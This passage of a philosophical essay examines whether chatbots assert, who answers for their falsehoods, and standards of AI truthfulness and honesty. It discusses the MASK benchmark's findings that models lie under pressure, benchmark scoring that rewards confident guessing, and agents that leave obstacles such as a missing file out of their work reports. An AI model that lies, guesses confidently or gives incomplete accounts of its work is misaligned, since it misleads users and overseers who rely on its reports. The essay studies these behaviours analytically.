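The third step rests on a comparison between walking away while a friend is mid-sentence, which calls for an apology, and closing the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering, which doesn't. Calling the chatbot's speech quasi-assertion does not help. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, chatbots are incapable of it, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, more like a reliable clock or a monkey's alarm call.

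The second step is the weak one. People owe each other respect in conversation because it is unfair to benefit from someone's efforts and give nothing back, but only someone who can be better or worse off can be treated unfairly. A system that can't be better or worse off might still reliably take account of what its user wants to know. Almotahari replies that no state of such a system could play the role of discursive respect, because imposing an obligation is essential to that role. But the role was to explain how hearers acquire knowledge, and it isn't clear why the explanation should need the obligation.

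Almotahari also applies Dummett's comparison of truth with winning to meaning. Someone who understands truth knows how to guide their assertions by it, just as someone who understands winning at chess knows how to guide their play by it. Guiding assertions by truth means getting things right for the hearer, which takes discursive respect. Almotahari concludes that language models don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and asks how they could then know what the sentence means. But the comparison seems to count against this argument, because a chess program is superb at guiding its play by which positions are wins, although nobody could treat it unfairly.

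### Four kinds of theory

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use the running example of SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank refuses her a mortgage. Even if the score means that Lucie is a high risk, one can ask whether the program is committed to that or merely represents her that way. To approach this question, they sort existing theories of assertion into four groups, according to whether they define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. They leave it to others to check whether a machine could satisfy each of these definitions.

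Theories based on effects are the easiest for a machine to satisfy, because the bank acts on the score as it would on a clerk's report. Theories that require a belief or an intention as the cause lead back to the earlier dispute. Theories based on norms raise the question of what it takes to be subject to a rule. A program can be trained to produce only well-supported sentences, but a self-calibrating thermometer can also be built to give only accurate readings, and nobody thinks it is obeying a rule. Theories based on commitment are harder still to satisfy. A chatbot that says "I apologise, that was wrong" has done what MacFarlane requires of someone whose assertion turns out to be untrue, but this doesn't settle whether it owed anybody the withdrawal.

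Cappelen and Dever predict that current theories will prove parochial, and that philosophers can find a more abstract notion of assertion that fits machines. They find the knowledge rule tempting for this purpose because their approach interprets AI systems in whatever way gives us the most knowledge. Williams and Bayne doubt that the project will succeed, since nobody has yet produced the more abstract theory or shown that it improves on current ones. The outcome matters little to Cappelen, who thinks we can do without the category of assertion even for people. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different things, because they conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency.

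### "You told me it was open"

Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines speak on behalf of people. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, she does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. A chatbot would likewise be a proxy for the person or company behind it, so complaints about what it says would go to that person or company.

Treating the machine as a proxy works well when someone has agreed to take responsibility for what it says, as a police department might with a system that issues traffic fines. Williams and Bayne point out that ordinary chatbot conversations have no such person. The developer has never heard of the pharmacy and has no view about whether it is open. Butlin and Viebahn add that a proxy with any freedom to decide what to say is itself asserting what the other person thinks, so the question of whether the machine can assert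 remains.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view leaves nobody responsible for some of what chatbots say. Someone who tells you something is answerable to you in particular for its truth. Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after the customer buys it. If the customer orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, since the company did not control the remark and had warned that the device would make mistakes. Nobody else seems responsible either. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they do not really speak, and prefers the first option.

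Löhr probably assigns the company too little responsibility. It chose to sell a device that states things as facts, and it could have made the device say "I think" more often. The publisher of a railway timetable is responsible for misprints that no one at the firm intended. Still, this is responsibility for a product, and Löhr is right that it differs from what Cora owed the man. "You told me it was open" was a fair complaint to make to Cora, but it doesn't quite fit a company.

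The table shows who would have to answer for the false statement on each view. Several of these philosophers mainly address other questions, so for them the last column gives what seems to follow from their position. The table includes Mallory's (2023) view, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that talking with a chatbot is a useful kind of make-believe and that the chatbot's words have meaning only within the pretence.

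| View | Has the chatbot asserted that the pharmacy is open? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no intentions | No | Whoever made or deployed it, as with a false notice |
| Proxy view | No, someone has asserted it through the chatbot | That person or company |
| Mallory | Only in the make-believe | Nobody for the words, though the makers may answer for the tool |
| Williams and Bayne | In part | Not the chatbot fully, though users can correct it |
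| Almotahari | No | Nobody has given their word, so only the makers could |
| Cappelen and Dever | It depends on the theory | The chatbot, if asserting is a kind of commitment it can have |
| Löhr | Yes, if we extend responsibility to it | The chatbot |

### Truthful and honest

People can set standards for what AI systems say without settling whether the systems assert anything. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the proposal from which much of the later discussion starts. They define three properties:

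- A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

An honest and undeluded system must also be truthful. A truthful system need not be honest, because it might say something true while believing the opposite, as Sartre's prisoner does. A system that believed nothing and said nothing would have all three properties, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness too. No system that says much can avoid every error in practice, and they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

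They recommend truthfulness as the main standard, mostly because it is easier to check. An inspector can find out whether the pharmacy is open without knowing what the system believes. A developer could evade an honesty standard by building a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Worse, if training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. And a large network of AI systems might mislead people even though no part of it said anything it disbelieved, as a company can by sending out a spokesperson who doesn't know the facts.

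But nobody can avoid falsehoods that were impossible to detect, so Evans and colleagues aim to prevent negligent falsehoods. These are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI systems of the time could do, and how much evidence the subject requires, but not on why the system made the statement. The developer is usually responsible for a negligent falsehood if the system was badly built, and the person giving it instructions is responsible if they caused the failure. If the system was misled by a source it had good reason to trust, there was no negligence and nobody should be penalised.

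This avoids the question of belief, but somebody must decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that governments or other interests could take control of the body that decides and use it for censorship. They would let a system say almost anything if it speaks cautiously enough. It could even say that the Earth seems flat, provided it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees.

Later researchers have often used "honesty" more broadly. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found many competing definitions and settled on two requirements: a model should recognise what it does and doesn't know, and it should faithfully express what it knows. The first requirement involves something like grounds, which Evans and colleagues had put under truthfulness and negligence.

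One common test of a model's stated confidence is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. This test is useful but easy to pass. If 70 of a city's 100 pharmacies are open on Sunday evenings, a model that answers "There is a 70 per cent chance that it's open" about each of them is perfectly calibrated, although its answers don't distinguish the open pharmacies from the closed ones. Researchers therefore also test whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and this model would fail that test.

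### One assistant in five situations

Suppose an AI assistant answers "The pharmacy is open" in situations like those of the five speakers. In Ada's case, it has just read a live feed showing the shop serving customers. In Cora's, it has read the published hours and cannot know that the pharmacist fell ill. In Ben's and Dan's, it has found nothing about the shop and gives an answer that only sounds likely. In Edith's, the feed shows that the shop is shut, but whoever set up the assistant has told it to send customers there anyway.

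| Situation | Truth | Belief | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: feed, shop open | meets | meets | meets |
| Ben: no information, shop open | meets | probably fails | fails |
| Cora: published hours, shop shut | fails | meets | meets |
| Dan: no information, shop shut | fails | probably fails | fails |
| Edith: feed says shut, shop shut | fails | fails | fails |

Ben and Dan believed their hunches, but the assistant may not believe what it says. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A speaker who gives a new answer each time doesn't seem to believe any of them. Such a system is not honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, because it states what it does not believe, but it isn't lying either, because it doesn't believe the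 opposite.

Under a rule against negligent falsehoods, the assistant would be at fault in Dan's situation but not in Cora's. Ben's is less clear. The assistant's statement was negligent if evaluators ask how likely it was to be false given what the assistant had to go on, but not if they use everything they know themselves, including that the shop was open. The first reading seems better for anyone who wants reliable assistants, because an assistant that guesses will sooner or later guess wrong, as in Dan's situation.

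### Lying under pressure

Many tests of honesty have really tested knowledge, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns something checkable, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The test then has three stages:

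1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral questions about the same matter, put to the model three times, establish what it believes. For yes-or-no matters, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. So a model that wrongly believes the rate was 4 per cent, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4 per cent of cases.

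Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from 2025 and earlier. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that honesty and accuracy are different properties, but the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

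The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers also raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples and therefore scores 73.4 per cent. But no model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, so at least 27.4 points of Claude's score come from examples in which it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief.

It is also debatable whether every answer the benchmark counts as a lie is one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt. In some, the model has private facts and the prompt encourages it to give the user a false story. In others, it continues a draft that already contains falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request. A user who requests disinformation knows that it is false, so the model has not deceived the user but has helped the user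 deceive others, as a ghostwriter might. That may be just as bad, but the fault is in what the model helps with, not in what it asserts in its own voice. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their examples and did not check for it in each answer.

### What a model believes

The benchmark also depends on what counts as a belief. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so, and will give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital.

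Evans and colleagues wanted a more demanding standard, on which the beliefs ascribed to a system should predict what it does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations that produce its behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose work Williams and Bayne describe, looked for such computations in two LLaMA models. They found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether the sentences fed to the model were true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false sentences as true and true ones as false, which showed that the patterns helped to cause the models' verdicts.

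Whether that amounts to belief is partly a matter of degree. It is harder to distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Suppose the assistant says the pharmacy is shut whenever someone asks neutrally, but says it is open when a prompt tells the assistant to act as the pharmacy's sales agent. The assistant might believe throughout that the pharmacy is shut and be lying to customers, or it might have no belief that persists when the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude the second possibility by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence. They also report that models later admitted to having lied, but an admission is another statement by the model, so accepting it requires trusting the model.

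How the assistant acts on the information would be better evidence. If it tells the customer that the shop is open but, in the same conversation, orders the customer's medicine from another pharmacy because this one is shut, lying is a much better explanation. People judge Edith the same way, by what she does when she has no reason to fool the man.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain why language models so often behave like Ben and Dan. The first part of their explanation concerns a model that has only learned to imitate text. They compare the task of producing statements with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, in a test where half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Their result is that

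production error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration and is normally small. The model sorts by accepting a statement only if its own probability for that statement is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, can only name one of 365 dates, and gives each a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is below the sorting test's threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date. Half the test consists of valid answers, which it wrongly rejects, so the sorting error is 1/2. With δ at zero, the production error must be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. This fits the fact that a model picking a date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365. The model could avoid the error by always saying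 "I don't know", but then it would poorly imitate the text it learned from.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should. Kalai and colleagues think this hasn't happened reliably because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 700 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 300, while Model B guesses and gets 30 of them right. Model B scores 730 and Model A scores 700, even though Model B gave 270 wrong answers and Model A gave none.

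| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Model B | 730 | 270 | 0 | 730 | 460 |

Model B scores higher, although it has made 270 false statements and Model A none. Developers who want a high score will therefore train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't be enough, and that the main benchmarks must stop penalising uncertainty.

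If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − k(1 − p) on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). That threshold is one half if a wrong answer loses one point and nine tenths if it loses nine. Such a test requires better grounds when mistakes matter more, much as Gerken and Goldberg do. It would not satisfy Williamson, because someone who said flatly that a lottery ticket had lost would still score well. The usual scoring is far more lenient than any of the philosophers' rules. Even the truth rule forbids Dan's answer, but the usual scoring just gives him no points for it, and it gives Ben the same point as Ada.

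### Speaking in one's own voice

Developers who write honesty rules for their models also have to say which sentences the rules cover. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it argues one side of a question, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role set up by the user. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, not misleading users was a default that explicit instructions could override.

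Both documents thus rely on something like Frege's distinction between force and content. A persuasive essay may contain the sentence "Nuclear power is the only answer", but a model that writes it on request does not assert it, just as an actor does not assert his lines. The exception is safe only as long as the user knows which sentences belong to the essay. If the user then asks, "Is that really true?", the model should answer sincerely.

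In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The Model Spec ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The usual scoring of benchmarks, by contrast, ignores the difference between no answer and a wrong one.

### What a report leaves out

Rules about assertion cover only what a system says, not what it leaves out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests were more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

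Suppose a user asks an assistant to update the opening hours of twelve pharmacies. It can't find the file for one of them, and reports, "I have updated the hours of the pharmacies in the north, south and east of the city." The statement is true and the assistant believes it on excellent grounds, so it meets the standards of truth, belief, grounds and knowledge. But the user will probably suppose that the work is finished. Mary misled John in much the same way when she told him about Valentino's illness and left out the date. The assistant may not have intended to mislead anybody, but the effect on the user is the same.

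Most of the standards for AI systems intentionally exclude omissions. Evans and colleagues say their standard should almost never require a system to divulge anything, and Ren and colleagues chose to measure only false statements. Both choices are reasonable, since every speaker leaves countless things unsaid and someone has to decide which omissions matter. A rule against harmful omissions therefore has to be a separate duty to inform. Anthropic's constitution includes one, under which Claude should share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh doing so. Under the 2025 Model Spec, it was misleading to deliberately withhold something that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that fails to mention that a file is missing may not have withheld that fact deliberately, so even that rule might not apply.

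Evans and colleagues suggest that users can partly protect themselves by asking further questions, such as "Is that everything you know about the topic?" If an assistant that left something out then answers that it updated all twelve pharmacies, it has said something false, which the rules do cover. But this works only if the user thinks to ask, and people who give an assistant a long task usually do so because they don't want to check every step.
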